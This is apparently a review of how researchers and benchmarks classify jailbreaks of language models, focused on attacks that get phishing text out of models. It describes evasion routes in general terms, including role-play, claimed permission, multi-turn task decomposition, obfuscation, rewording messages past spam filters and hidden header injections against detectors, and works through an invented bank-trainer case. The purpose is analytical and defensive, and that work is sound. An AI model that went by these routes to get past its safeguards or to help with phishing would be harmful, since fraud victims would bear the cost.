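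As a baseline for these success rates, the forbidden questions got a prohibited answer 42% of the time on average without a jailbreak, because models readily answered questions in some restricted categories, such as political activities. Questions about illegal activities succeeded only 3% of the time without a jailbreak; with a jailbreak, they succeeded 42% of the time on average. None of the 16 categories is phishing or fraud by name, so the results don't establish where a phishing request would fall between the categories models readily answer and those they usually refuse.

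The scheme is hard to apply in practice because a defender sees only the prompt and has to guess how it was produced. A person and a search program could arrive at the same sentence, which would then belong to two families. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) partly avoids this problem by using a coarser division between token-level attacks, which search over the small pieces of text that a model reads, and prompt-level attacks, which work with the meaning of whole instructions. Prompt-level attacks usually read more naturally, so a reader can often tell the two apart, but a division into only two groups gives little other information about an attack.

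A classification can also leave out whole families of jailbreaks because of its purpose. *BELLS-O* (2026) tests supervisors, the separate programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs. It sorts jailbreaks into language and symbol obfuscation, cognitive and psychological hacking, and semantic and structural manipulation. It excludes prompts that an automated attacker refines against a particular model, on the grounds that they are tied to that model. This is reasonable for a test meant to apply to any model, but one of the excluded methods is among the feedback-based attacks that survived all eight defences in the comparison by Chu and colleagues. A supervisor could therefore do well on the remaining categories and still miss some of the attacks that are hardest to filter.

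### By the cause of the failure

Some researchers classify jailbreaks by the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks this way. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third cause, lack of robustness, and a category for attacks that combine causes.

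One classification treats the causes of jailbreaks as regions of the text a model learns from, with each response scored separately from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for harmfulness. Competing objectives arise where a response scores highly on both, and mismatched generalisation arises in the region that safety training did not cover. Lack of robustness arises where safety training included harmful examples but too few of them, so that a small change such as a typing error can make the model answer.

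This approach is useful because each cause suggests a repair. Broader safety data should help with mismatched generalisation, while competing objectives call for a better balance between helpfulness and caution. Peláez-González and colleagues also divide mismatched generalisation according to where the attacker intervenes. If the unusual material is in the prompt, the provider can screen it before the model reads it. If the attacker instead manipulates the answer during generation, for example by changing the output settings, screening the prompt is of little use and the provider has to withhold those controls, which is impossible with an open-weight model.

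The weakness of classifying jailbreaks by cause is that the prompt alone doesn't show the cause. Text that safety training never covered differs only in degree from text it covered too thinly, and outsiders can't check the training data of closed models. Researchers therefore assign causes by judgement and sometimes disagree. *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, like Wei and colleagues before it, attributes attacks that dictate the start of the model's answer to competing objectives, while Peláez-González and colleagues attribute them to mismatched generalisation. Measurements inside models might eventually settle such cases, but in those described earlier, reworded prompts fit neither of the original causes neatly.

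The mixed category is another difficulty, because labelling an attack "mixed" doesn't identify a single weakness to repair. The category holds ten published attacks, including those that Wei and colleagues designed to demonstrate their two causes. Peláez-González and colleagues conclude that mixed attacks are the most persistent threat, because a defence aimed at one weakness doesn't fix the others. This sounds plausible, but their paper reviews the literature and doesn't test the claim. One attack that they list as exploiting all three weaknesses also appears in the comparison by Chu and colleagues, where it had the highest success rate, 87%, until Prompt-Guard reduced it to zero. One case doesn't refute the general claim, but it does show that an attack can exploit several weaknesses inside a model and still be easy to recognise from outside.

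### By the mechanism at the time of use

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared benchmarks for AI systems, needed to classify jailbreaks for testing. An earlier version of its jailbreak benchmark, 0.5, described its attacks as template-based, encoding-based or optimisation-based. These labels mix two principles, because a reader can see encoding in a prompt, while optimisation is a way of finding a prompt. The same prompt could easily fit both labels.

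Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, set out the replacement, version 0.7, in February 2026. They sort attacks by how a single prompt manipulates the model when somebody uses it. There are four families:

- Perturbation changes the surface of a request, through misspelling or paraphrase, and keeps its meaning.
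- Encoding abuse hides the request in another representation, such as a code or a rigid data format.
- Overt carriers openly try to override the model's rules, through direct instructions, personas or templates.
- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt are arranged, for instance a harmless context followed by a harmful core.

The families branch into narrower categories, and every prompt must go into exactly one of the narrowest, which the paper calls leaves. The researchers drafted this tree from existing knowledge, then tried to place attacks from the literature of 2015 to 2025 in it. Whenever an attack fitted two places or none, they tightened the definitions or, if that failed, changed the tree. They stopped when every attack had exactly one place and another round changed nothing.

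Maple and colleagues classify jailbreaks separately from hazards, the kinds of harm an answer could cause. A request for a phishing message would have one label for the harm and another for the method of getting it past the safeguard. Testers can then check whether a model that resists disguised requests for one kind of harm also resists them for another. Informal collections of jailbreaks tend to overrepresent famous role-play templates and underrepresent less visible methods. If the mix of attacks changes between two tests, a model can seem to have improved when only the test has changed. Fixed categories address these problems by letting testers sample each family of attacks evenly. Testers can also report the loss of safety under attack, which MLCommons calls the resilience gap, for each family.

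Because each prompt is sorted into only one place, Maple and colleagues leave prompts that combine methods, with none clearly dominant, for future versions. They also exclude attacks that take several turns, attacks in other languages and attacks that depend mainly on deceiving people, such as phishing campaigns. This last exclusion concerns what happens after a message reaches its victim. The scheme still covers a single prompt that tries to get a phishing message out of a model, but not task decomposition across several turns.

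The tree is also inconsistent. It is supposed to classify prompts only by what an observer can see in them, but it divides the perturbation family into "plain" changes, which somebody makes by hand for one prompt, and "transfer" changes, which come from automated rewriting or sustained probing and are meant for reuse. Paraphrases appear in both groups, so two people labelling the same paraphrase would have to know its history to agree, which is the difficulty with sorting by production method.

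The paper lists six requirements for a benchmark classification and finds that only its own scheme meets all six. The scheme of Peláez-González and colleagues meets one. The other schemes weren't designed for benchmarks, so missing these requirements counts less against them. MLCommons says the publication is not a benchmark release. Its evaluators, the programs that judge answers, may be less reliable on some families of attack than on others. Until someone measures this, Maple and colleagues don't think their results can support strong claims about how robust any system is.

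### A hierarchy built from human attacks

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, also sort jailbreaks by mechanism, but they can give one attack several labels and they include multi-turn conversations. They refined categories from earlier work using a red-teaming challenge, an organised attempt to make a model misbehave. The 48 participants were taking a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome, and each had a two-hour session with Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English.

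The challenge had nine tasks. Some asked participants to obtain biased, private, harmful or false content, and others asked them to break rules that the organisers had written into the system prompt, such as keeping a word secret. None was specifically about phishing. The challenge produced 1,364 dialogues, nearly all in Italian, with about three adversarial prompts each. The researchers labelled every dialogue by hand and found a successful attack in 185 (14%).

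The hierarchy has three levels, with seven families at the top. Two labels outside the hierarchy cover plain requests and ready-made triggers found by automated methods in other studies.

| Family | Definition | Dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, a fiction or a harmless-seeming context | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets the model aims that compete with safety | 624 | 11.9% |
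| Cognitive overload | Distracts or overwhelms the model with complex tasks | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Applies argument or social pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Plants examples, false premises or gradual steps in the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the form of the request | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access or an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11.0% |
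| Automatic attacks | Uses ready-made triggers | 51 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Asks plainly | 110 | 6.4% |

Giarrusso and colleagues use "data poisoning" to mean material that a user plants in the conversation. The name is confusing because security researchers, including Maple and colleagues, normally use it for corrupting a model's training data.

The rows add up to 2,457 labels for 1,364 dialogues, because most attacks combined techniques. People attacking a model by hand seem to do this routinely, which is a serious problem for any scheme that allows only one label per prompt, because it has to pick a dominant technique or drop the attack. Multiple labels describe the attacks more faithfully, but they don't show which technique was responsible for a success, so a family's success rate may be due to the techniques that usually accompany it.

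The success rates also depend on which tasks people attempted. One task, breaking an arbitrary restriction, had a 48% success rate and skewed the overall results. Because of this, and because the only target was a single small model, the rates for the seven families (9.4% to 17.2%) are too close to rank. The gap between these families and plain requests is more informative, though the same caution applies.

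Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchy helps an automated judge detect jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 dialogues and asked it to name the jailbreak technique or answer "benign". All 91 contained successful attacks, and the researchers had left out attacks on the system prompt, where malicious intent is subjective. GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attempts without the hierarchy in its instructions and 78.0% with it. With the hierarchy, it caught 13 attempts it had missed before and missed 2 it had caught. It missed 18 both times.

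The improvement is probably real. If the hierarchy had made no difference, a change in either direction would have been equally likely, and a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would come up less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the dialogues as independent, which is doubtful because the dataset counts branches of a conversation separately. The improvement may not mean the judge got better at telling jailbreaks from harmless requests, because the test contained no harmless dialogues. A judge that labeled every dialogue a jailbreak would have scored 100%, and a long list of jailbreak techniques in the instructions might make a judge more likely to label any dialogue a jailbreak. This matters a great deal for phishing, since security trainers and banks send requests that look much like an attacker's. The improvement was also minimal on the task of obtaining content that causes non-physical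 harm, where phishing would most naturally belong.

In a second test, GPT-5 received the whole exchange except the model's last answer and had to identify the techniques. Providing the hierarchy raised the share of correct labels it found from 22% to 26% at the top level, from 14% to 20% at the second, and from 17% to 23% at the third. A judge can evidently detect a jailbreak attempt without being able to identify the technique, which is good enough for blocking a conversation but a poor basis for automatically counting which techniques people use.

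### By place in a wider attack, or by severity

The OWASP and MITRE ATLAS catalogues help companies that defend whole systems place jailbreaks among other threats. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists ten risks for applications built on language models. In the 2025 edition, jailbreaking comes under the first risk, prompt injection, and phishing has no entry of its own. The list covers what can go wrong with an application, and a phishing message that a chatbot writes for a criminal mostly harms somebody who never uses the application.

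Maple and colleagues class OWASP's list as risk-centred, meaning it groups attacks by outcome. They consider this grouping useful for audits and for explaining risks to non-specialists. It is too coarse for testing, because a disguised request and a role-play request can fall under the same risk, and a tester couldn't tell which one had got past the model's safeguards.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, arranges its ATLAS catalogue by the stages of an attack. Each stage, such as gaining initial access to a system, is called a tactic and contains the techniques used to achieve it. Phishing is a technique for gaining initial access, with a narrower entry for targeted phishing that uses a language model. Jailbreaking is a separate technique for getting around a model's restrictions. An adversary who jailbreaks a model and sends the resulting message would therefore appear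 under both. If the model wrote the message in response to a plain request, only the phishing entry would apply. An investigator can use ATLAS to describe a whole incident and show how one step leads to the next, but it does little to distinguish one jailbreak from another, as the other classifications do.

None of these schemes shows which jailbreak to deal with first. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommended that the US government collect reports of jailbreaks centrally and assess their severity, and that the response be matched to the severity (CNAS, 2026). The following month Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that get models to help with cyberattacks. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it.

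The scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
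- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Assessors can raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero.

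This makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it works poorly for phishing. Criminals can already write phishing emails or get them from models that don't refuse, so a jailbreak that yields an ordinary one adds little. That jailbreak could be rated level 0 even if it worked every time and anyone could use it. The harm from phishing comes largely from the number of messages, which a scale that begins with the gain in capability isn't designed to measure.

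It is also unclear how much phishing the scale covers. The cyber safeguards Anthropic described alongside it prohibit smishing and phishing that delivers malicious software. They do not cover fraud and scams, including social engineering with no malicious software or other cyber context, though separate classifiers handle some of the excluded topics. An email that tricks someone into typing a bank password could count as a scam, or as credential theft, which Anthropic lists among the high-risk activities it expects to block.

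## How has the production of phishing text with language models been classified?

General classifications of jailbreaks describe how a request gets past a safeguard. They leave out much of what goes into a phishing message, such as facts about the victim or later rewriting to help it past a spam filter. Chen and colleagues' review is the most detailed attempt to classify the whole process of producing the text. Its scheme changed substantially between the November 2025 version, which covered 44 studies, and the 2026 version, which covers 56.

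### The 2025 version: what guides the model

The 2025 version sorted studies by what steered the model towards phishing text. In data-guided production, the attacker trains a model on existing phishing messages. In prompt-guided production, the attacker gives the model instructions. In adversarially guided production, the attacker tests the model's text with a detector or evaluator and uses the results to improve the next attempt.

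In an early example of the adversarial type, Khan and colleagues (2021) treated phishing as a game in which GPT-2 wrote the emails and a phishing classifier was the defender. In a 2024 study by Fairbanks and Serra, one model wrote candidate emails while a second scored them against a quality threshold and returned feedback.

The prompt-guided category had the most subdivisions. Chen and colleagues separated prompts written by people from prompts written by a model, and divided the human-written ones into templates, conditional prompts, and sequential prompts. Templates had slots for a brand, the reader's age or occupation, or a principle of persuasion. Conditional prompts had the model assemble parts of the text according to a stated condition, and sequential prompts spread the request over a conversation. The main example of model-written prompts was a 2024 study in which Roy and colleagues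 had GPT-4 produce variants of a human-written prompt, then gave the variants to a language model to obtain phishing text.

These categories overlap, because an attacker can train a model on phishing messages, prompt it and also use a detector's feedback. Fairbanks and Serra's writing model needed a prompt too. Chen and colleagues' discussion of future research in the same version named two main approaches, prompting and training on phishing data, which suggests that they did not consider the adversarial category quite equal to the others.

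For safeguards, the larger problem is that "prompt-guided" covered both requests that evade a refusal and requests that don't try to. A template that names a brand makes the email more specific but doesn't hide the request's purpose, while a conversation that starts with harmless questions may hide it for several turns. Chen and colleagues recognised this difference in their discussion, where they attributed the risk in sequential prompting to the gradual disclosure of intent without any single malicious instruction. They recommended that evaluations follow the whole interaction, and also found that most methods in the literature were still static and confined to one turn.

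### How the review chose its studies

Chen and colleagues screened 10,400 records to arrive at the 56 core studies of the 2026 version, or about one record in 186. With so many exclusions, the result depends heavily on whether the reviewers applied the criteria consistently. They measured this with kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

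Here pₒ is the share of records on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each said yes. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers scored 0.73, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

The same kappa can correspond to quite different amounts of disagreement. If two reviewers each accept 10% of records, chance agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and a kappa of 0.73 means that they agree on about 95% of records. If each accepts half, chance agreement is 0.5, and the same kappa means that they agree on about 87%. In both cases, kappa measures agreement on which studies belong in the review, not on how to classify them. Agreement on classification is probably harder to reach, since it is easier to judge whether a study is relevant to phishing than which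 of several features of an experiment is the main one.

The 2025 version based conditional prompting on a 2024 study by Daniel Kang and colleagues, who wrote requests in the style of a small computer program. The 2026 version doesn't cite that study, so the new collection also isn't simply the old one with twelve additions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that publication and indexing bias may affect their selection, and that preprints and models keep changing. Research on phishing by text message, QR code and phone call is also sparse, so the scheme reflects email better than the other channels.

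### The 2026 version: what the attacker controls

The new scheme has nine categories, which Chen and colleagues call stages, each representing one factor the attacker controls. The first two columns of the table below follow their definitions of eight stages, with short names, and the third adds what each factor implies for a model's guardrails.

| Stage | What the attacker controls | Implication for the model's guardrails |
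|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct request | An openly malicious request | The purpose is visible, so the attacker succeeds only if the model grants it |
| 2. Role or framing | The identity or situation in which the request appears | The request may seem acceptable, or the model may leave its usual character |
| 3. Group context | Details of a scenario, group or organisation | The text becomes more fitting, but the purpose may remain visible |
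| 4. Target information | Facts about a particular victim, or current information about a target | The request can resemble ordinary personalisation |
| 5. Multi-turn interaction | How the task unfolds over a conversation | A check on one turn may miss the purpose |
| 6. Rewriting | The wording of a phishing message, with its intent preserved | The model may treat the job as editing |
| 7. Form of communication | How the victim receives the message or takes part in the exchange | The change is aimed at the victim and need not hide anything from the model |
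| 8. Automated workflow | A system that generates, evaluates, refines or selects prompts | One refusal matters little, because the system can try again |

None of these eight factors is the model itself. Some studies trained a model further on phishing messages, which can weaken its refusals as well as improve the phishing text it writes, so by the scheme's logic these studies belong in the ninth stage.

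The factors fall into three broad groups: what the attacker tells the model (stages 1 to 5), the message that reaches the victim (rewriting and the form of communication), and the system that writes it (automation and further training).

Chen and colleagues say explicitly that an attacker doesn't have to complete the stages in order, though the word "stage" unfortunately suggests otherwise. An attacker can start with facts about a victim and never use a role, or rewrite an old phishing email without having asked a model to produce one. The stages also aren't numbered by danger or skill. Someone whose plain request succeeds at stage 1 doesn't need the automated workflow at stage 8, and a workflow can run for hours and produce nothing useful.

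Experiments often involve several factors, so Chen and colleagues assign each study a primary stage based on the factor it manipulates and evaluates. For example, if every prompt contains the victim's job title but only half give the model a role, the experiment belongs at stage 2 because only the role varies, even though all the prompts use target information. If the role stayed constant and the job title varied, the experiment would belong at stage 4.

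Under the same rule, some obvious features don't count as stages. A study of phone scams enters stage 7 only if it manipulates the structure of the communication, not merely because it uses a telephone. The choice of model isn't a stage either. Chen and colleagues treat the model's identity as a property of the attack. In their tests, they reconstructed Roy and colleagues' automated workflow, kept it fixed and changed only the model. They assigned a stage to a dataset in those tests only when the documentation showed which factor its makers had manipulated.

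This rule sorts the literature as an experimenter would, by the variable under test. The number of studies at a stage therefore reflects what researchers chose to test, which may have little to do with how often criminals use the method. The rule is also hard to apply when a study changes two factors together. Fairbanks and Serra used their loop of writing and scoring to reword phishing emails that detectors already caught, so their study would fit stage 6 for the rewriting or stage 8 for the loop. Chen and colleagues accept that hybrid methods may span stages and describe the framework as non-exhaustive.

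### Where the familiar evasion routes went

The change of principle moved the main evasion routes to different places, and gave some of them a clear place for the first time.

| Route | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | An ingredient of human-written prompts | Stage 2, role or framing |
| Claimed permission | No category of its own | Closest to stage 2 |
| Obfuscation of the request | Closest to conditional prompting | Closest to stage 2, with a poor fit for coded formats |
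| Task decomposition | Sequential prompting, if spread over turns | Stage 5, multi-turn interaction |
| Rewriting a finished message | Divided between two parts of the review | Stage 6, rewriting |

The new scheme most improves the classification of role-play. The 2025 version included a system, built earlier by Chen and several of the same colleagues, that combined an expert role for the model with a label for the desired type of text, a set of topic words and a template. It classified the whole combination as human-written prompting, which did not indicate whether the role mattered. Under the 2026 rule, a study that tested the role would go to stage 2 and one that tested the topic words would go elsewhere, so the label would reflect the evidence as well as the method.

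Claimed permission fits stage 2 because it presents the request as part of a legitimate activity. Role-play is also in stage 2, but a filter can disregard a fiction much more safely than a claim of permission, because the claim may be true.

The treatment of task decomposition is more precise than before, but stage 5 still combines it with progressive elicitation. In decomposition, every part of the task is harmless on its own. In progressive elicitation, the user starts with innocent questions and gradually asks for more sensitive material, as in the multi-turn method that Singh and colleagues studied in 2023. Unlike decomposition, progressive elicitation gives a filter that reads one message at a time some chance of catching a late turn, if the request has become explicit by then.

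Stage 5 is also based on an interaction between an attacker and a model, so it doesn't obviously cover an attacker who splits a job among different models, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments, or among accounts that the provider can't connect. A study of such methods might be classified at stage 8 if software coordinated the parts, but that label would indicate only the automation, not the splitting.

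Obfuscation is the hardest technique to place in the scheme. Neutral wording fits reasonably well in stage 2, because leaving out suspicious words changes how the request is framed. A request in code or another unusual format fits less well, because it adds no role, story or justification. The closest example in the 2025 version was Kang and colleagues' program-like requests, and because the scheme no longer includes that study, obfuscation of the request is now harder to find in it. General jailbreak classifications, by contrast, usually give obfuscation its own category.

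### Disguising a request is different from rewriting a message

Obfuscation and rewriting both replace suspicious wording with innocent wording, but they target different safeguards. An attacker uses obfuscation to disguise a request and get it past the model's refusal training and the provider's filters, before any phishing text exists. Rewriting starts with an existing phishing message, possibly one that a person wrote years ago, and changes it to get past the recipient's spam filter.

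*A systematic literature review of large language models in phishing attack generation* (Sivaneswaran, Hewage and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example of the second kind. Researchers had GPT-4o rephrase emails from an established collection of fraud messages, then compared how accurately three widely used filters classified the original and rephrased sets.

| Filter | Accuracy on original emails | Accuracy after rephrasing |
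|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 97.88% | 92.00% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.75% | 89.75% |
| Proofpoint | 95.88% | 93.00% |

These drops mean the error rate nearly quadrupled for Gmail, from 2.12% to 8%, and more than tripled for SpamAssassin, though most emails still received the right label. The test doesn't measure how hard it is to get a model to write a phishing message from scratch, because the researchers started with phishing messages.

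Rewriting does involve the model's guardrails in one respect, since the model could refuse to reword a fraudulent message. An attacker who expects a refusal might present the job as ordinary editing, which would combine a disguised request with a rewrite. It would then be necessary to measure separately how often the model edited the message and how often the edited message passed the spam filter.

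Sivaneswaran and colleagues report that rewritten emails evaded detection at rates of 0.19 to 0.98 across eight models. But the method also placed hidden instructions in the email headers, where the recipient wouldn't see them. This is a prompt injection against the detector, so the rates can't be attributed to better wording alone.

Chen and colleagues' 2025 version had no single category for such work. It listed Fairbanks and Serra's paraphrasing under adversarially guided production, but discussed Afane and colleagues' study of rewritten phishing emails under textual characteristics, as evidence that rewriting shifts the vocabulary towards harmless language. Both fit in Stage 6. That category is still broad, though, and detectors in Chen and colleagues' own benchmark responded differently to three ways of rewriting the same messages.

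### What the change of principle gains and loses

The best reason to classify by the controlled factor is that much phishing production has no characteristic form of prompt. An automated workflow might produce a role-play prompt on one attempt and a neutral business request on the next, so classifying by wording would split a single method across several categories. It would also largely miss rewriting and further training, where the important change is to the message or the model.

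Controlled factors also suit experiments, because a researcher can hold the request constant, add facts about the victim, and attribute any difference in the text to those facts. A defender can ask who can observe each factor. For example, the provider can see a multi-turn conversation but may never see a message that the attacker rewrites on a private computer. Chen and colleagues use the stages this way when they map existing defences onto them.

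Classifying by stage loses information about why a safeguard failed. Persona prompts and reworded prompts affected models differently in Chua and colleagues' internal measurements, yet both could count as framing at stage 2. A developer who knew only the stage couldn't tell an enforcement gap from a failure to recognise the harm.

The stage also doesn't show whether there was a safeguard to evade. A study can reach stage 4 because details about a victim were added to a plain request that the model granted without resistance. Stage 7 may involve only a change in how the victim experiences the exchange. The nine stages classify ways to produce phishing text, and only some of them are ways around a refusal. Role and framing, multi-turn interaction and some automated workflows are the clearest cases of evasion. Direct requests are a useful comparison because they show how much an attacker can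 get without these techniques.

A single label also hides the other components of a hybrid attack, as it does in MLCommons' scheme. That is tolerable when a study isolates one factor, but someone investigating a real campaign can't rely on an experimenter to identify the main factor.

### Reviews organised by product

Sivaneswaran and colleagues cover much of the same literature but organise it by what the model produces and what the attacker gains. Their main headings for attacks are emails, websites, images and voice, and the scale and quality of campaigns. They searched five academic databases for work from January 2023 to April 2025. From 142 records, they kept 66 after the first selection and 50 after reading the abstracts, and included 36 in the review. Some of the 36 concern only detection.

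Under this arrangement, Roy and colleagues' study is listed twice, for its emails and for its websites. Chen and colleagues classify the same study by its automated production of prompts. The product headings are more useful to a company deciding whether to worry about emails or cloned login pages. But they show little about how the researchers obtained either one, so a plain request and an elaborate jailbreak can fall under the same heading if both produced an email.

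The arrangement also suits the question of how much language models add to phishing, on which the reviewed studies disagree. Sivaneswaran and colleagues conclude that models lower the technical barrier and make phishing more convincing. In an article included in their review, Divakaran and others expect models to increase the quantity of phishing more than its quality. They argue that attackers already had tools for spelling and translation, and that modern filters also examine the sender, links and attachments. A classification by evasion route wouldn't group these studies together, because they disagree about what happens once the attacker has the text.

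Ways around safeguards get one short subsection, based on a single article by Gupta and colleagues. The subsection lists jailbreaks, reverse psychology, model evasion and prompt injection side by side. These categories overlap, since someone can use reverse psychology as a jailbreak. Prompt injection in the strict sense is a different kind of attack. The comparison that follows covers how readily two chatbots write attack code, which is weak evidence about phishing messages.

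The search method probably contributed to this thin coverage. Sivaneswaran and colleagues required each record's title, abstract or keywords to include the word "phishing" and a term for generative AI. The search would therefore miss a general jailbreak study that included phishing among its test prompts but didn't mention it in those fields. The models in the generation studies are also old and rather uniform. Seven studies used ChatGPT, while Claude, Mistral and Phi were used in one each.

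They classify Microsoft's Phi as a closed model that people mainly reach through an API, but Phi-3, the version in the generation studies, is an open-weight model. This mistake matters in a review of phishing because it implies that the model has a layer of protection that it doesn't have.

### Reviews of AI in cyberattacks more broadly

Wider reviews place phishing among other uses of AI for attack. Kumar (2026) covers 167 studies in a framework of threats, defences and evaluation, and lists personalised phishing, jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate threats. A jailbreak that produces a phishing email therefore falls under two entries, much as it does in MITRE's catalogue. Chen and colleagues instead treat manipulation of the model as one part of producing the phishing message. Kumar's arrangement suits a general inventory, because jailbreaks matter for many reasons besides phishing,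 but it separates the jailbreak from the phishing email it produces.

Some classifications predate the wide use of chatbots. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes a review by Mirsky and colleagues, first released in 2021, that identified 33 offensive capabilities of AI and grouped them by purposes such as automation, stealth, information gathering and credential theft. Mirsky and colleagues also surveyed experts, and those in academia and industry considered impersonation the greatest threat overall. These purposes can outlast particular models, since attackers will want to steal passwords whatever software they use. Grouping by purpose doesn't separate models that refused at first from those that complied immediately, but there was less reason to do so in 2021.

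*On the Offensive Potential of AI* (Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) applies one set of technological criteria to 95 academic papers, 38 presentations from security industry events, the responses of 549 people in a user study and the opinions of 12 experts. The criteria cover harm to people as well as to computer systems, which matters for phishing because the immediate victim is usually a person. Including sources outside academia can reveal uses of AI that academics have neglected. The shared criteria make the sources comparable in content but not equally reliable, because a layperson's fear, an expert's forecast and a working demonstration are different sorts of evidence.

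A companion article, *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on AI from attacks that use AI, and distinguishes AI as an attacker's tool from AI as an attacker's assistant. It places spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person or organisation, at the delivery step of the cyber kill chain, a standard model of the stages of an intrusion, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal. Jailbreaking a model to get a phishing message is both an attack on AI and an attack that uses AI, because the attacker defeats the model's safeguards and then uses its output against someone else. If the model complies with a plain request, the attack only uses AI.

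## Do the classifications agree on the same case, and what do they leave out?

One way to compare the classifications is to apply them to the same case. Suppose a user tells a model, without offering evidence, that they train staff at a bank. Over several turns, the user asks for separate parts of a message and then asks the model to reword the result. No single turn asks for a phishing message.

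### One case under five schemes

Yi Liu and colleagues' 2023 scheme sorts by the form of the prompt, while Peláez-González and colleagues sort by the cause of the failure. Maple and colleagues sort by mechanism and allow one label per prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues also sort by mechanism but allow several labels per dialogue. The 2026 version of Chen and colleagues' review sorts by the factor the attacker controls. The case is invented, so the entries below are judgements based on each scheme's definitions.

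| Sorting principle | Claim to train staff | Parts requested over several turns | Rewording of the result | Label for the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt form | Pretending | No clear place | Closest to attention shifting | None, because the scheme labels single prompts |
| Cause of failure | Competing objectives | No category | Closest to lack of robustness | Competing objectives or mixed |
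| Mechanism, one label | Composition and ordering | Out of scope | Closest to perturbation | None, because the case has several turns |
| Mechanism, several labels | Benign context framing | Decomposition or incremental poisoning | Instruction masking | Every label that applies |
| Controlled factor | Stage 2, role or framing | Stage 5, multi-turn interaction | Stage 6, rewriting | Depends on which factor a study varied |

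The schemes come closest to agreeing on the user's claim, because all five have a category for a setting that makes a request seem acceptable. Peláez-González and colleagues give a similar example, a harmful request presented as an educational question, which they attribute to competing objectives.

The classifications agree least on a phishing request split into fragments. Maple and colleagues include fragments that a single prompt asks the model to recombine, but exclude the same fragments spread over several turns, because the right label would depend on the state of the conversation and how the attacker adapts. Giarrusso and colleagues have two possible categories for the multi-turn version, in different families. Decomposition applies if the model receives fragments and later has to recombine them, and incremental poisoning applies if the requests become more harmful from turn to turn.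 If a user asks for an account notice and then a deadline, the person or program assigning the labels would have to decide whether the deadline is more harmful than the notice.

The rewording is hard to classify for a different reason. Peláez-González and colleagues and Maple and colleagues use "paraphrase" to mean a change to the attacker's request, but here the model rewrites its own output. Giarrusso and colleagues' "instruction masking" fits better, because it includes asking a model to rephrase malicious text. But that label applies only if the person classifying the case judges the text to be malicious, and a message assembled from harmless parts may look like an ordinary bank notice.

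The schemes disagree partly because some label prompts, while others label dialogues, published attacks or the methods that studies tested. The bank case could therefore add nothing to one scheme's count, one attack to another's and three techniques to a third's. Comparing frequencies across schemes is unsafe without going back to the original conversations.

An attacker who pretends to be a trainer would receive the same labels under every scheme as an honest trainer who typed the same words. The labels describe the content of a conversation, so they are evidence of an attack only if something else shows that the claim to be a trainer is false.

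### Where the boundaries are hard to draw

Chen and colleagues' second stage includes both giving the model an expert role and claiming to be a researcher. Giarrusso and colleagues treat these as separate techniques and found signs that people use them differently. Role-play was the most common technique in combined attacks. It was used 331 times, and 240 of those uses gave the model the identity of another AI system. Benign context framing, which presents a request as research or a controlled experiment, was the technique that participants most often used alone. It was also the only technique that appeared in successful attacks on all nine tasks.

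Claims of permission are hard to classify even with separate categories. The trainer's claim about the purpose of the request is benign context framing. If the user adds that a senior manager approved the exercise, the claim also fits Giarrusso and colleagues' category for appeals to authority, which is part of the persuasion family. A claim that the model itself is running with special permissions belongs to privilege escalation. A workable rule is to classify a statement by whom it is about. A statement about the user that outside evidence could confirm is claimed permission, while one that gives the model a character is role-play.

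Neutral wording raises a deeper problem, because a coder has to know the user's intent to classify it. Maple and colleagues put paraphrase and euphemism under perturbation, which changes the surface of a request but preserves its intent. The same request for an account notice could come from a bank employee or from someone who wants a phishing message and avoids saying so, and only the second is obfuscation. Relying on intent conflicts with Maple and colleagues' aim of classifying prompts by their observable properties alone.

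The problem doesn't arise in a test set, because the testers start with a harmful request and alter it themselves. People coding real conversations rarely have the original request. They could adopt a rule of applying the obfuscation label only when the conversation contains some trace of the original, such as a plainer request that the model refused. This rule would miss users who chose neutral wording from the start, but it would avoid labelling ordinary bank staff as attackers.

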